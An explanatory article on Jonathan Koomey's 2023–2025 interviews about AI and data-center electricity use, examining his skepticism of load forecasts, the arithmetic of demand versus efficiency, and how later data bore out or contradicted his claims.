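# Jonathan Koomey's interviews on AI and data-center electricity, 2023–2025

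## Who Koomey is and where he gave these interviews

Data centers are buildings full of computers that store files, run websites and, increasingly, train and operate artificial intelligence. They use a lot of electricity, and utilities have to estimate years ahead how much more data centers will need, because power plants and transmission lines take years to build and customers pay for them over decades. Total US electricity use had hardly grown for about twenty years. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, technology companies started building data centers much faster, and utilities, banks and consultants began to forecast a steep rise in load, the demand for electricity on the grid.

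Jonathan Koomey has studied the electricity use of computers since the early 1990s, and he became a regular source for journalists who wanted a skeptical view of forecasts of AI and data-center electricity use. In podcasts and press interviews from 2023 to 2025, he argued that forecasters claimed to know more than they could and that many of their numbers were probably too high.

### His work on computing and electricity

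Koomey worked from 1984 to 2003 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government research laboratory in California, where he founded and led the End-Use Forecasting group. End-use forecasting estimates energy demand by adding up what refrigerators, lights, computers and other equipment use.

Koomey often retells a story from those years in his interviews. Around 2000, near the end of the dot-com boom, a couple of analysts were claiming that computers already used 13 percent of US electricity and that the internet would need half of it within ten years. Koomey's team calculated that computers used 3 percent, he said in 2025 on Catalyst, a podcast from the climate-technology outlet Latitude Media. He said the experience left him wary of such projections because the people promoting them always seemed to have an interest in fast growth.

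Engineers know him for Koomey's law, the observation that the number of computations a machine could do with a fixed amount of energy doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000. In 2016, Koomey and the engineer Samuel Naffziger published a recalculation showing that the doubling had taken about 2.6 years since 2000.

After LBNL he taught at Stanford and founded Koomey Analytics, the research firm he still runs. He kept working with LBNL and helped write its December 2024 report to Congress on data-center electricity use, one of the main official estimates in the debate. Two months later he and two co-authors published a guide to electricity demand growth with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. He also criticizes other people's estimates.

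Koomey has continued his more technical work alongside the interviews. *MIT processor database just released* (Koomey, 2026) describes a public database of computer chips that he and his colleague Zachary Schmidt started about five years earlier and later merged with a project at MIT. The database went online in November 2026.

### The interviews, 2023 to 2025

The earliest of Koomey's interviews about AI's power needs is UPSTACK Podcast's *Powering AI Solutions*, which he dates to 2023 in *Featured Talks*, a list on his website. Two hosts from the technology company UPSTACK asked him about the electricity behind AI, the hype of the dot-com years and how the industry had coped with big energy demands before. His other appearances that year had little to do with AI. He did a webinar with the magazine Physics World in May and a podcast with the technology site TechArena in June, both about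 a climate textbook he had written with Ian Monroe, as he explained in *We talked with Allyson Klein at Tech Arena*.

The evidence of what Koomey told audiences about computing in 2023 is fragmentary. The blog archive attached to his *PBS show on energy and environmental effects of data centers* lists a February 2023 talk to the Rotary Club of Salinas, California, on misconceptions about the energy and environmental impacts of information technology. TechArena's industry report *Compute Sustainability 2023* (2023) credits him with published figures showing that data centers used about 1 percent of the world's electricity and all information technology used 3 to 4 percent. People in the industry were quoting 3 to 3.5 percent for data centers alone. He seems to have been saying at that point that computing used a fairly small share of electricity and that people habitually exaggerated it.

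On April 3, 2024, Koomey appeared on Shift Key, a podcast that the journalist Robinson Meyer of Heatmap hosts with Jesse Jenkins, a Princeton professor of energy systems engineering. The episode, *A Skeptic’s Take on AI and Energy Growth*, discussed whether AI would overwhelm electricity markets or whether utilities were using that prospect to argue for gas plants. In *I appeared on the Shift Key Podcast on April 3, 2024*, Koomey described the conversation as focusing on load forecasts. He wrote more bluntly in a short blog post that year, *If you think new electricity load growth is a crisis, think again*, that utilities were encouraging a "crisis mentality" for self-interested reasons and on incomplete data, and that readers should take none of their claims at face value.

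On July 11, 2024, Koomey joined a four-guest panel on Forum, a call-in program of the San Francisco public radio station KQED. The hour-long episode, *What Is The Carbon Cost of Our Digital Lives?* (2024), dealt with personal habits such as saving photos to the cloud. Koomey advised listeners to stop worrying about them. In *KQED Forum today about our digital carbon footprint*, he wrote that an individual's digital footprint is small and shrinking, and that much of the equipment draws the same power whether it is idle or busy, so one person's clicks make no difference. He suggested flying less and replacing gas furnaces with heat pumps. His reasoning applies to a single user of machines that are already running. A utility can't use it to predict what happens when a company installs a hundred thousand new ones, which interviewers increasingly wanted to know.

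His list also includes a 2024 discussion with TechArena on AI and sustainability. The rest of that year's interviews were with magazines. Leonard (2024) quoted him in *The Carbon Footprint of Amazon, Google, and Facebook Is Growing*, published in Sierra, the Sierra Club's magazine. Koomey said utilities had a "vested interest" in a story of surging demand, because they make money by selling electricity and a forecast of growth helps persuade regulators to approve new plants. He guessed that AI accounted for perhaps a tenth of the electricity data centers used. Leonard also talked to Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, who thought the problem was severe. In December, The New Republic published *What If Tech Execs Don’t Really Need All These Data Centers?*, in which Koomey said that nobody had any idea how much electricity AI would use in three to four years. He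 also complained that the hype was keeping people from discussing whether the computing was worth its electricity.

Koomey's busiest stretch of interviews was early 2025, partly because of the Bipartisan Policy Center report and DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose AI model appeared to match leading American ones with far less computing. That February, Wong's *The False AI Energy Crisis*, in The Atlantic, quoted him as seeing no explosive demand for electricity at the national level. Later that month, St. John cited more practical worries from Koomey in *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That's a big problem*, an article on utility planning for the energy news site Canary Media. One worry was that developers approach five utilities about a project they will build only once.

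Catalyst followed on March 6, 2025. Its host, Shayle Kann, is an investor at Energy Impact Partners who thought the conventional forecasts were roughly right, and he pressed Koomey harder than most interviewers did. The Prompt with Trevor Noah, a five-minute video on whether AI could help or hinder the move to clean energy, came out on March 28. Microsoft, which is also on Koomey's client list, published it on YouTube, according to getAbstract's *Can We Increase Sustainable Energy with AI?* (2025). One more podcast, Shared Everything's *AI Is Challenging the Old Efficiency Rules*, has no date on its episode page. It covers many of the same topics as Catalyst, including infrastructure limits, who should bear grid costs, and the danger of assuming infinite demand for AI.

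These appearances differ a lot in how much of Koomey's reasoning they preserve. Latitude Media published a full transcript of Catalyst, which is the best place to follow one of his arguments from start to finish, though it contains errors (DeepSeek appears at one point as "Deepsea"). The magazine and news articles quote him directly, but reporters chose the quotations. The episode pages for UPSTACK, Shift Key and Shared Everything have descriptions of about a paragraph, which show what each conversation was about but are not enough to attribute a detailed argument to him.

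Koomey's emphasis appears to have shifted over these interviews. In 2023, he was mostly correcting people who overestimated computing's electricity use. By March 2025, he was telling Kann that data centers had gone from about 2 percent of US electricity to 4.4 percent in a few years, and that another doubling wouldn't surprise him. The dispute had moved from current use to the reliability of forecasts and who should pay if they turn out wrong. Some of this change may reflect the questions he was asked, since hosts were far more likely to bring up utility planning in 2025 than in 2023. He kept telling the dot-com story throughout, and he remained suspicious of numbers from people who profit when the numbers are big.

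### The arithmetic behind his argument

When Kann asked what range of projections he had seen, Koomey declined to start with the quantities. He wanted first to set out the two things that drive them. Written as an equation, his framework is:

**electricity use = service demand ÷ computing efficiency**

Service demand is the amount of computing that users want done, such as AI queries, web searches or training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model). Computing efficiency is the amount of computing done per unit of electricity. It depends on the chips but also on the software, how busy operators keep their servers, and how much power goes to cooling, so Koomey's law describes only part of it.

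If demand for computing grows sixfold while efficiency improves threefold, electricity use doubles.

The historical example Koomey cites most often is the period from 2010 to 2018. He told Kann that the computing output of data centers rose about sixfold in those years, as in the first example, but their electricity use rose only 6 percent. For both figures to hold, efficiency must have improved by a factor of about 5.7 (6 ÷ 1.06). Computing therefore grew by about 25 percent a year and efficiency by about 24 percent. Small differences between these rates can greatly change total electricity use. If efficiency had improved by 15 percent a year instead, it would have roughly tripled over the eight years, and electricity use would have doubled, as it did in the first example.

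This also explains how competent forecasters can disagree so widely. In an invented example, an analyst thinks service demand could grow threefold to twelvefold over a decade, and efficiency twofold to sixfold. Electricity use could then fall by half (3 ÷ 6) or rise sixfold (12 ÷ 2). Anyone who publishes a single number has picked values for both demand and efficiency, and Koomey complains that most forecasters never state the values they chose.

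The equation is true by definition, so it can show what a prediction assumes but can't predict anything itself. Its two terms also aren't independent, because more efficient computing is cheaper and so attracts more use, which economists call the rebound effect. Even so, Koomey (2026), in *New report out today*, still uses the division between service demand and efficiency to explain to regulators why data-center forecasts are uncertain.

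A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the amount it uses over time. A site drawing one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh. Developers and utilities usually talk in gigawatts because they have to build equipment for the highest draw, while researchers who estimate annual consumption work in terawatt-hours. Converting between the two requires an assumption about what share of its full power a site draws on average. Leonard opened the Sierra article with the five-gigawatt data center that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing in 2024. It would consume about 44 TWh a year at full power, or about 31 TWh at an average of 70 percent.

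On Catalyst, Kann described a bet with a friend about whether US data-center capacity would double by 2030, and put the current figure at 20 or 25 gigawatts. Koomey replied that he didn't remember the number in gigawatts and gave data centers' share of national electricity instead. That share measures energy rather than capacity, and it also changes when other users' consumption changes. Koomey then noted that total US generation was lower in 2023 than in 2022. Part of any rise in the share that year therefore came from the smaller total.

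Koomey accepts that data centers' electricity use is growing and expects that to continue for the next few years. He considers every forecast past two or three years a guess, and he told Kann that anyone who claims to know the figure for 2035 is "just making it up." He worries most about the alarm, because people who believe they are in a crisis "make big mistakes," as he told The New Republic, and a utility that makes one can spend billions on power plants its customers don't need.

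## Which figures on data-center electricity he disputes

### The dot-com claims

The analysts in Koomey's dot-com story were Peter Huber and Mark Mills, who argued in Forbes in May 1999 that Americans would have to dig more coal to run their personal computers. They estimated that all computers used 13 percent of US electricity and that the internet alone used 8 percent. Koomey's team estimated 3 percent for all computers. Its estimate for the internet was 1 percent, according to *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, 2026), the slides for a talk to Ohio manufacturers.

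Koomey's correction has held up. Computers' electricity use would have to grow by about 32 percent a year to go from 3 percent of a constant total to 50 percent in ten years. Data centers' electricity use did grow fast, doubling between 2000 and 2005, or about 15 percent a year, but then growth slowed.

Koomey's slides list similar mistakes, including a claim, about 2,000 times too high, that a wireless PalmPilot used as much electricity as a refrigerator. He treats this history as a reason to distrust today's forecasts, but the comparison is weaker there. The argument in 2000 was about machines already in use, which a careful team could count, while today's forecasts depend on the servers that will be running in 2030, which nobody can count yet. Today's forecasts also start from a much better estimate of current US use, which usually comes from LBNL, whose researchers corrected the 13 percent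 claim.

### What data centers used in 2022

Analysts still disagree about how much electricity data centers used in recent years. On Latitude Media's Catalyst podcast, Koomey gave the example of two estimates that the International Energy Agency published in 2024 of the electricity used by the world's data centers in 2022. He said the January estimate was 50 percent higher than the October one.

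In January, the IEA's *Electricity 2024* (2024) put the combined electricity use of data centers, AI and cryptocurrency at 460 TWh. Cryptocurrency accounted for 110 TWh of that, according to S&P Global, which leaves about 350 TWh. Data Center Dynamics reported that in October the agency published a range of 240 to 340 TWh, excluding cryptocurrency and data networks. The 350 TWh figure is about 46 percent above the bottom of that range, 21 percent above its middle and 3 percent above its top.

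Koomey's "50 percent" is fair only for the bottom of the IEA's October range. He was more careful in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das 2025), a Bipartisan Policy Center study, which noted that the top of the range matched the January estimate. Its better objection was that the IEA had not explained either number well enough for anyone to reproduce it. The IEA's later work supports the upper end of the range. *Energy demand from AI* (IEA 2025) put data centers at 415 TWh in 2024, after five years of growth averaging 12 percent a year. Working back at that rate gives roughly 330 TWh for 2022.

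Other evidence supports Koomey's general point better than the example he chose. In a presentation, IEA (2024) itself described the historical data as "quite patchy and uncertain," and Enlit World reported the agency's finding that estimates of data centers' share of US electricity in 2022 ranged from 1.3 to 4.5 percent. Recent estimates still differ widely. McCarthy (2026) cited an Energy Institute figure of nearly 313 TWh for US data centers in 2025, while *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), LBNL's latest count, put the 2024 total at 192 TWh. If both were right and counted the same things, consumption would have risen 63 percent in a year. Koomey blames the uncertainty on companies keeping their data to themselves and on market research firms taking a year or more to release the data they collect.

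### Forecasts from chip sales and past growth

Nvidia designs many of the chips that run AI, and Koomey told Kann that forecasters usually assume "NVIDIA's business plan is our growth forecast." They take the number of AI machines the company expects to sell and estimate how much electricity those machines will use. Koomey objects that Nvidia may sell fewer, that buyers may use them differently, and that better methods may do the same work with less hardware.

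Koomey is partly right about how forecasters work. The IEA describes near-term industry projections of server shipments as the key input to its model, though it also considers limits on supply. Smith and colleagues used shipment forecasts from the research firm IDC, whose analysts draw on manufacturers' production plans, chip-factory capacity and memory output. Those forecasts use more information than one company's sales plan, but they still depend on the industry's expectations. The 2024 LBNL report that Koomey co-wrote also used shipment forecasts.

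Between LBNL's 2024 report and its 2026 update, analysts cut some projections of AI chip shipments for 2030 by as much as half. These cuts are weaker support for Koomey than they appear, because projected revenue rose over the later part of that period, as customers were expected to buy fewer but more expensive and more powerful chips. LBNL's new estimate of US data-center electricity use in 2028, 464 TWh, still fell in the middle of its old range.

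Koomey complains that consultancies take a recent growth rate and extend it. St. John reported that he was referring to McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group. Boston Consulting Group had suggested that US data centers could use as much power by 2030 as two-thirds of the country's households. But when Koomey and colleagues compared the consultancies' growth rates with past ones, McKinsey's was similar to the rate of about 9 percent a year that data centers sustained from 2005 to 2010, and Boston Consulting Group's was close to the 16 percent a year from 2000 to 2005.

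The 2024 LBNL report projected that data centers' share of US electricity would rise from 4.4 percent in 2023 to between 6.7 and 12 percent in 2028. Even if total US consumption stayed constant, data-center use would have to grow 9 to 22 percent a year. Both consultancies' projections are roughly within this range. Koomey and colleagues had a stronger case against the research firm Brownridge, which projected growth of 28 percent a year worldwide through 2030.

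They thought growth of 16 percent or more was unlikely to last long in an industry that had become so much larger. Growth that fast continued in 2025. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* put that year's global increase at 17 percent, and S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) gave a 25 percent rise in the grid power supplied to US data centers, including cryptocurrency mines. Extending a trend is a crude way to forecast, but it has worked so far and can work for several years.

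### One project, several utilities

A developer planning one 500-megawatt (MW) data center might ask five utilities what they would charge to supply it. If each utility adds 500 MW to its forecast, the five forecasts together add 2,500 MW, of which 2,000 MW will never exist. At full power all year, the data center would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours (TWh), but the forecasts would include nearly 22 TWh.

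The utilities could correct the total by each weighting the project's demand by its chance of winning the project. If all five have the same chance, each would count 100 MW, and the total would be the correct 500 MW. But each utility's figure would still be wrong for its own territory, because one utility will have to supply all 500 MW and the other four won't supply any.

No one knows how often developers propose the same project to several utilities, because developers keep their searches secret and utilities don't share the inquiries with one another. Koomey's *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (2026) treats the extent of duplication as an open question, which is more cautious than he sounds in interviews.

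Many others agree with him that the forecasts are too high. London Economics International (2025), a consultancy, concluded that the data-center development business leads to over-forecasting. Microsoft, itself a large builder of data centers, complained in 2024 that Georgia Power's forecast included projects whose developers hadn't chosen a location. Levy (2025) reported that by November 2025 lawmakers and regulators were wondering whether they could trust utilities' forecasts at all.

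Estimates of the size of the error differ widely. James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, has said that the queues of interconnection requests may be three to five times what developers will build, and Koomey now quotes this in his talks. The consultancy Grid Strategies compared utilities' forecasts with other methods and found that the forecasts may overstate data-center demand by as much as 40 percent, according to Canary Media. Much of the difference may be because Burke was talking about raw requests, while many utilities discount or leave out doubtful projects before they publish a forecast.

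EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026) reports that Texas's main grid operator had a preliminary count of about 177 GW in requested connections in November 2026. LBNL's central estimate implies about 148 GW of connections for all U.S. data centers in 2030. If that estimate is even roughly right, much of the Texas queue won't turn into running data centers by then. One reason is that some requests are duplicates, and another is that some developers apply with land but no customer.

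### Is national demand exploding?

For the Bipartisan Policy Center study, Koomey and colleagues gathered the forecasts that 14 utilities and balancing authorities (organizations that balance electricity supply and demand across a region) had filed with federal regulators. The 14 accounted for about three-quarters of US generation in 2023. Their generation had risen slowly since 2009, and their forecasts had typically been too high. Their 2023 forecasts jumped to 26 percent growth by 2033, or about 2.4 percent a year. Georgia Power expected 75 percent growth.

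The study found no explosive growth in actual US electricity use, and correcting commercial and industrial sales for weather and rooftop solar hardly changed the result.

Koomey's later figures show no growth from 2018 to 2023, followed by increases of 2.1 percent in 2024 and 2.4 percent in 2025. In August 2026 he called explosive growth "a local phenomenon," found in parts of Virginia, Texas, Georgia, California and Ohio but absent from many states. Of the four Ohio utility areas he examined, only AEP Ohio had grown significantly in recent years. Local increases elsewhere can be very large. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2025) forecast that demand on the main Texas grid would rise 7 percent in 2025 and 14 percent in 2026.

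Koomey is right that growth of 2 percent a year isn't explosive, but it is a sharp change for a country whose electricity consumption grew by 0.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2023. EIA calculates growth of 1.7 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, compared with 0.1 percent from 2005 to 2019, and attributes the change to data centers. Starting from 2020 exaggerates the change a little, because the pandemic held down demand that year.

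The recent increases are also close to what the utilities predicted. National consumption grew by about 4.6 percent over 2024 and 2025 combined. The 26 percent growth that utilities forecast in 2023 would have meant about 4.7 percent over two years if spread evenly. Two years are too few to judge a ten-year forecast, particularly if utilities expected most of the growth later, but the jump that Koomey and colleagues highlighted doesn't look unreasonable so far. EIA expected another 2.2 percent in 2026, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). Utilities have since forecast much faster growth, which Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) put at a combined 5.7 percent a year for the next five years. That is more than double any annual growth recorded nationally in this boom, and Koomey's skepticism is much better justified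 for that forecast.

### The LBNL report and the flat total

On Catalyst, Koomey asked how data centers could more than double their share of US electricity while the total stayed flat. He had worked on both trends.

LBNL's 2024 report estimates data-center electricity use from the bottom up. It starts with shipments of servers and other equipment, estimates how many machines are still running, multiplies the number of each type by its average power draw, and adds electricity for cooling and other losses. For example, a million servers that draw 500 watts each would use about 4.4 TWh in a year, or 5.7 TWh if cooling and losses add 30 percent. Using this method, the report estimated that data centers' share of US electricity rose from about 2 to 4.4 percent, the increase Koomey cited to Kann.

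A flat total can easily hide a change of that size. In a country that uses 4,000 TWh a year, data centers with a 2 percent share use 80 TWh. If their share grows to 4.4 percent of the same total, they use 176 TWh, and everyone else has to use 96 TWh less, a cut of only 2.4 percent. More efficient appliances and a mild winter might be enough to achieve that. If data centers then double again, the others have to save another 176 TWh, or 4.6 percent, to keep the total flat, and the growth becomes hard to miss.

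Something like this seems to have happened in the United States after 2023. IEA figures in *Data Centers Drove Half Of All Growth In US Electricity Use* (2026) attribute about half of the country's 2025 increase in electricity use to data centers. Koomey and colleagues had reasoned that any significant new data-center load should show up in commercial and industrial sales, which fell slightly between 2022 and 2023. But savings by shops, offices and factories could hide data-center growth there too. The flat national numbers were good evidence against a national emergency, but they revealed little about data-center growth.

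The same study estimated that, even in its highest forecast, data centers would account for 25 percent of the growth in US electricity use between 2020 and 2030. It assumed that cars, heating and industry would switch to electricity quickly. Data centers accounted for half of the increase in 2025, twice that share, though one year doesn't refute an estimate for a decade. Koomey (2025) announced the study on his blog and wrote that data centers would make up at most 25 percent of electricity *demand* by 2030. This was presumably a slip, since the study's own figure for that was about 8 percent.

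LBNL's range for data centers' share of US electricity in 2028, 6.7 to 12 percent, was wide because the researchers set every uncertain assumption to its high value for the top and to its low value for the bottom, as Smith and colleagues later explained. They didn't name a most likely result. Reuters' headline, *US data-center power use could nearly triple by 2028, DOE-backed report says* (2024), reflected the top end. Avi Shultz, who directed the Energy Department's industrial efficiency office, defended the estimate as pretty reliable and told Canary Media that even the low end was "very real." At that low end, data centers' share would still rise by half in five years.

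Koomey doesn't deny this growth, but he disputes the upper part of the range. He told St. John that high forecasts may leave out future gains in efficiency. LBNL's 2026 update estimated that data centers used 4.7 percent of US electricity in 2024, at the bottom of the range it had expected. The figure was low mainly because Nvidia and its competitors had shipped fewer AI chips than analysts first thought and because LBNL revised its assumptions about how much power servers draw when they answer users' queries. LBNL's central estimate still had consumption more than doubling in the four years to 2028.

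### Who gains from the numbers

Koomey's charge that utilities profit from high forecasts is well founded, since in most of the country they earn a guaranteed return on the power plants and lines they build. They also have a better reason to forecast high, which is that a blackout is worse than an idle power plant, as Koomey acknowledges in his slides. Technology companies want capacity to be available if they decide to build, and consultancies sell advice about the boom. "You get attention when you make aggressive forecasts," Koomey told St. John, though he has also received a good deal of attention as a skeptic.

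Nvidia funded the Bipartisan Policy Center study. In its acknowledgments, Koomey also disclosed funding for other work from LBNL, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft and the chip-design software company Cadence. Amazon's cloud division later funded a 2026 paper on water use, in which he and his co-authors found that Amazon used the least water per unit of computing electricity among the operators that published figures. They said they had kept full control of the analysis.

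Some of these companies' interests conflict. Nvidia benefits when investors believe that demand for its chips has no limit, but a power crisis blamed on AI could bring restrictions and local opposition. A study that treats data centers as one of several causes of load growth is useful to Nvidia because it puts less of the blame on AI. Koomey has also said things his funders probably wouldn't have asked him to say, such as that forecasters shouldn't rely on Nvidia's sales plans and that data centers should pay the whole cost of supplying them with power.

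Readers can check Koomey's utility figures against the federal filings he took them from, regardless of who paid for the study. The LBNL estimate is harder to check. Its method is public, but much of the shipment data comes from commercial research firms, and Smith and colleagues thanked equipment makers and data-center owners for commenting on their assumptions.

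## Whether AI demand will outgrow gains in efficiency

The forecasts for 2028 and 2030 depend mostly on whether demand for AI will grow faster than its efficiency improves. Koomey and Shayle Kann argued about this for most of the March 2025 episode of Latitude Media's Catalyst. Kann expected demand to stay ahead for at least a few years, while Koomey thought efficiency would catch up, as it had before.

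### Kann's case

In early 2025, developers and hyperscalers (companies such as Amazon and Google that run the largest data centers) were competing for any site with a good power supply. Kann described a common belief that demand for AI computing far exceeded what anyone could supply, and that data centers would therefore grow as fast as the grid allowed.

DeepSeek briefly weakened that belief. Kann said DeepSeek's model did the same work with less than a tenth of the energy, and shares in power companies such as Constellation Energy fell. Then the hyperscalers announced even more spending. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, explained why with the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. If AI gets cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total electricity use rises.

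Kann's argument works even if demand is finite, as long as it exceeds supply by enough that chips, transformers, power and labor run short before customers do. For example, a company might have a 100-megawatt grid connection and a long waiting list. If new chips do twice as much computing per unit of electricity, the company serves twice as many customers and still draws 100 megawatts. Efficiency reduces its electricity use only after the waiting list is gone.

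Koomey replied that this was "effectively the same thing" as assuming infinite demand, and that the industry had never properly examined the assumption. But a large backlog that lasts a few years is much more plausible than infinite demand. When Kann said that demand wouldn't be the limiting factor in the near term, Koomey only added, "In the next few years."

Kann has been right about the near term. Smith and colleagues reported in LBNL's 2026 update that a shortage of dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, was holding back the AI chip market. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), which Koomey reviewed before publication, expected a shortage of memory for AI chips to last through at least the end of 2027. By November, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) was describing power grids as the real bottleneck.

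These shortages also slow the growth of electricity use, which was part of Koomey's argument. He told Kann that software and money move much faster than transformers and power lines. The IEA likewise considers the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely because of these bottlenecks, despite booming investment.

### Cheaper AI and the rebound effect

Koomey's first answer to the Jevons paradox was that rebound effects are usually small, about 10 to 20 percent. If a more efficient car would save its owner 100 liters of fuel a year, the owner drives a little more and burns 10 to 20 of those liters. For the paradox to hold, the extra driving would have to burn more than 100 liters. Koomey said the effect is small because energy is a small share of costs, about 7 or 8 percent of GDP. Kann objected that energy is a large part of a data center's running costs. Koomey agreed that it mattered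 more there, but said it was still less than half of the total because the equipment costs so much.

This is a good argument about chips that only save electricity. If electricity is a fifth of the cost of answering a query, a chip that halves the electricity needed cuts the cost by 10 percent. Customers would have to double their use in response to that 10 percent cut before the electricity saving disappeared.

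DeepSeek, however, had reduced the computing itself, which saves on chips and buildings as well as electricity. If a new method halves the computing, the cost can fall by nearly half, and a doubling of use becomes much more plausible. Evidence from cars is little help in predicting the effect of a price cut that large. Koomey seems to have recognized this, since he told Kann that it was a mistake to tie the argument to efficiency and that the real question was whether demand was infinite.

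The IEA found that the energy used per AI task had fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, yet AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If these data centers ran only AI tasks and all tasks were alike, they would have handled about 15 times as many as the year before. But people also moved to heavier uses, such as video generation and agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own), which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. If an agent's task uses 1,000 times as much energy as a text query, replacing one query in every thousand with an agent's task roughly doubles total energy use.

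Demand outgrew gains in efficiency by a wide margin in 2025. But this doesn't show that the efficiency gains caused the growth, as they must for the Jevons paradox to apply. Some of the new use came because the models could do more, and people would have wanted those new capabilities even if prices had stayed the same.

### Whether customers will pay for it

Koomey also doubted that people would buy as much AI as the industry planned to sell. He said AI companies had improved their models mainly by using more computing power, and that a tenfold increase typically improved accuracy by 10 to 30 percent. Such increases were feasible while the industry was small, he said, but another tenfold or hundredfold increase would require a huge amount of construction.

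AI models still produced made-up answers. Koomey pointed out that companies are liable for what their agents do, whether human or computer, and gave the example of AI telling people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. He wasn't sure anyone could prevent such errors in systems that work with probabilities and learn from human writing that is full of mistakes. Kann thought the models were getting better at avoiding false answers.

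Koomey's examples came from Google's AI search summaries in 2024. These were a free feature, so they were weak evidence of what businesses would later buy. According to the IEA, the major model providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue within about a year. Demand kept growing, though errors may have kept some customers away. In his August 2026 slides, Koomey lists accuracy as one reason for "increasing user resistance," along with copyright, the environment and local politics. He also acknowledges that agents are pushing demand up.

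Local politics may matter more than accuracy. A 2026 Heatmap poll found that 75 percent of Americans would oppose a data center near their home. As Robinson Meyer observed, many people use AI voluntarily but still don't want one nearby, so their opposition limits where companies can build more than it reduces demand for AI.

Koomey's doubts about revenue have held up better. He said OpenAI was "hemorrhaging cash" and that he saw no obvious way for it to become profitable without much more demand and higher prices. Kann largely agreed, citing a friend at the venture capital firm Sequoia who had asked where AI companies would find the $600 billion in revenue needed to justify their investments. Kann guessed that the figure was closer to $2 trillion by then, and called the spending a leap of faith.

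Revenue has since grown quickly, but so has investment. The IEA put the capital spending of five large technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise another 75 percent in 2026, to at least $700 billion. Companies can no longer pay for all of this themselves, so the pace of construction depends partly on investors and could slow if lenders lose confidence, even while customers are waiting. Koomey's slides list poor returns on investment as a possible constraint, marked "(maybe)," and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

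### Where more efficiency could come from

For decades, chipmakers shrank transistors and lowered their voltage at the same time, which let chips run faster without using much more power. In the early 2000s, Koomey explained, they got the voltage down to about one volt and couldn't go much lower. They then began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip to work in parallel.

Koomey thought other methods could still make AI orders of magnitude more efficient. Engineers can design a chip for one kind of task instead of many, and write the software to suit it. Better algorithms can also eliminate much of the computing. His example was the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. With 20 cities, checking every route means checking about 60 quadrillion, but a method known since the 1960s needs only about 400 million steps. Gains from chips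 and software multiply, so a chip that is three times as efficient, running software that needs half as much computing, uses a sixth of the electricity.

Koomey thought the industry hadn't yet tried very hard to improve efficiency because it was busy building. He told a story about Steven Chu, a former director of LBNL, whose staff asked for a 40-megawatt supercomputer. Chu told them the lab didn't have the power, so they redesigned it to use 16 or 18 megawatts.

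The IEA's finding of a tenfold annual improvement supports Koomey's view of how much room there was for efficiency gains. It is harder to tell how much of the remaining room the forecasts leave out. Special-purpose chips already made up 27 percent of AI chip shipments in 2024, and the industry forecasts that Smith and colleagues used show about the same share in 2030. LBNL's estimates therefore include the special-purpose chips that companies already plan to buy, but Smith and colleagues deliberately left out technological breakthroughs.

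Chu's staff also wanted only one supercomputer, whereas an AI company with 40 megawatts available and customers waiting would probably build two of the redesigned machines.

### Whether the 2000s can happen again

Koomey is confident that efficiency will eventually catch up because of the history of data centers. After their electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005, companies started working on efficiency, and use hardly rose from 2010 to 2018 even though computing grew sixfold. Kann asked whether AI would follow the same path, with a few years of fast growth and then a longer period of slow growth or none. Koomey called that "a reasonable way to think about it." Kann suggested that the slowdown might come after about three more years, but Koomey wouldn't commit to a date.

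Much of the earlier improvement came from companies moving their computing from inefficient server rooms to hyperscale data centers, which had better cooling and kept their machines busier. Kann pointed out that AI already runs in hyperscale data centers, so the industry can't make that move again. If an old server room uses one watt on cooling and other overhead for every watt its computers use, removing the overhead halves its consumption. A modern site that uses only a tenth of a watt on overhead for each watt of computing can save at most 9 percent by removing it.

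Operators could also cut the electricity used per task by keeping AI servers busier. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030 the AI servers answering users' queries will run at 20 percent of their computing capability, and that an idle AI server draws 20 percent of its full power. If power rises linearly with load, a server draws 36 percent of its full power when running at 20 percent of capability and 52 percent when running at 40 percent. Doubling its workload would then cut the electricity per task by 28 percent. Operators may struggle to achieve this, because queries arrive unevenly and users don't like to wait.

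Koomey's better reason for expecting the earlier slowdown to repeat is that AI companies pay for their own electricity and equipment, so they save money by using less of both. He conceded that this incentive is weak during a boom, when companies mainly want to build quickly. The earlier slowdown shows that efficiency can overtake demand, but it is only one case, and demand for computing was then growing by about 25 percent a year, much more slowly than AI use has grown recently.

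### "Probably that's about it"

Near the end of the episode, Kann asked Koomey about his bet that US data-center capacity would more than double by 2030. Koomey replied that another doubling wouldn't surprise him, "but I would say probably that's about it." He expected growth to level out afterward. He hedged this long-range forecast and said he hated making such predictions, but it still doesn't fit well with his earlier statement that nobody could know how much electricity data centers would use in 2035.

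Koomey then considered what would happen if data centers doubled their share of US electricity from 5 to 10 percent over five years. If the country uses 4,000 TWh a year, their consumption would rise from 200 to 400 TWh. That is an increase of 40 TWh each year, or 1 percent of the national total. Koomey thought electric vehicles, heating and industry might add another 1 or 2 percent a year, for total growth of up to about 3 percent a year, which he considered manageable.

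The calculation assumes that total US electricity use doesn't change. If it grew by 3 percent a year, 10 percent of it would be about 464 TWh after five years, and data centers' use would have more than doubled. But the calculation's result has been close so far. IEA figures attribute half of the 2025 increase in US electricity use to data centers, or about one percentage point of growth.

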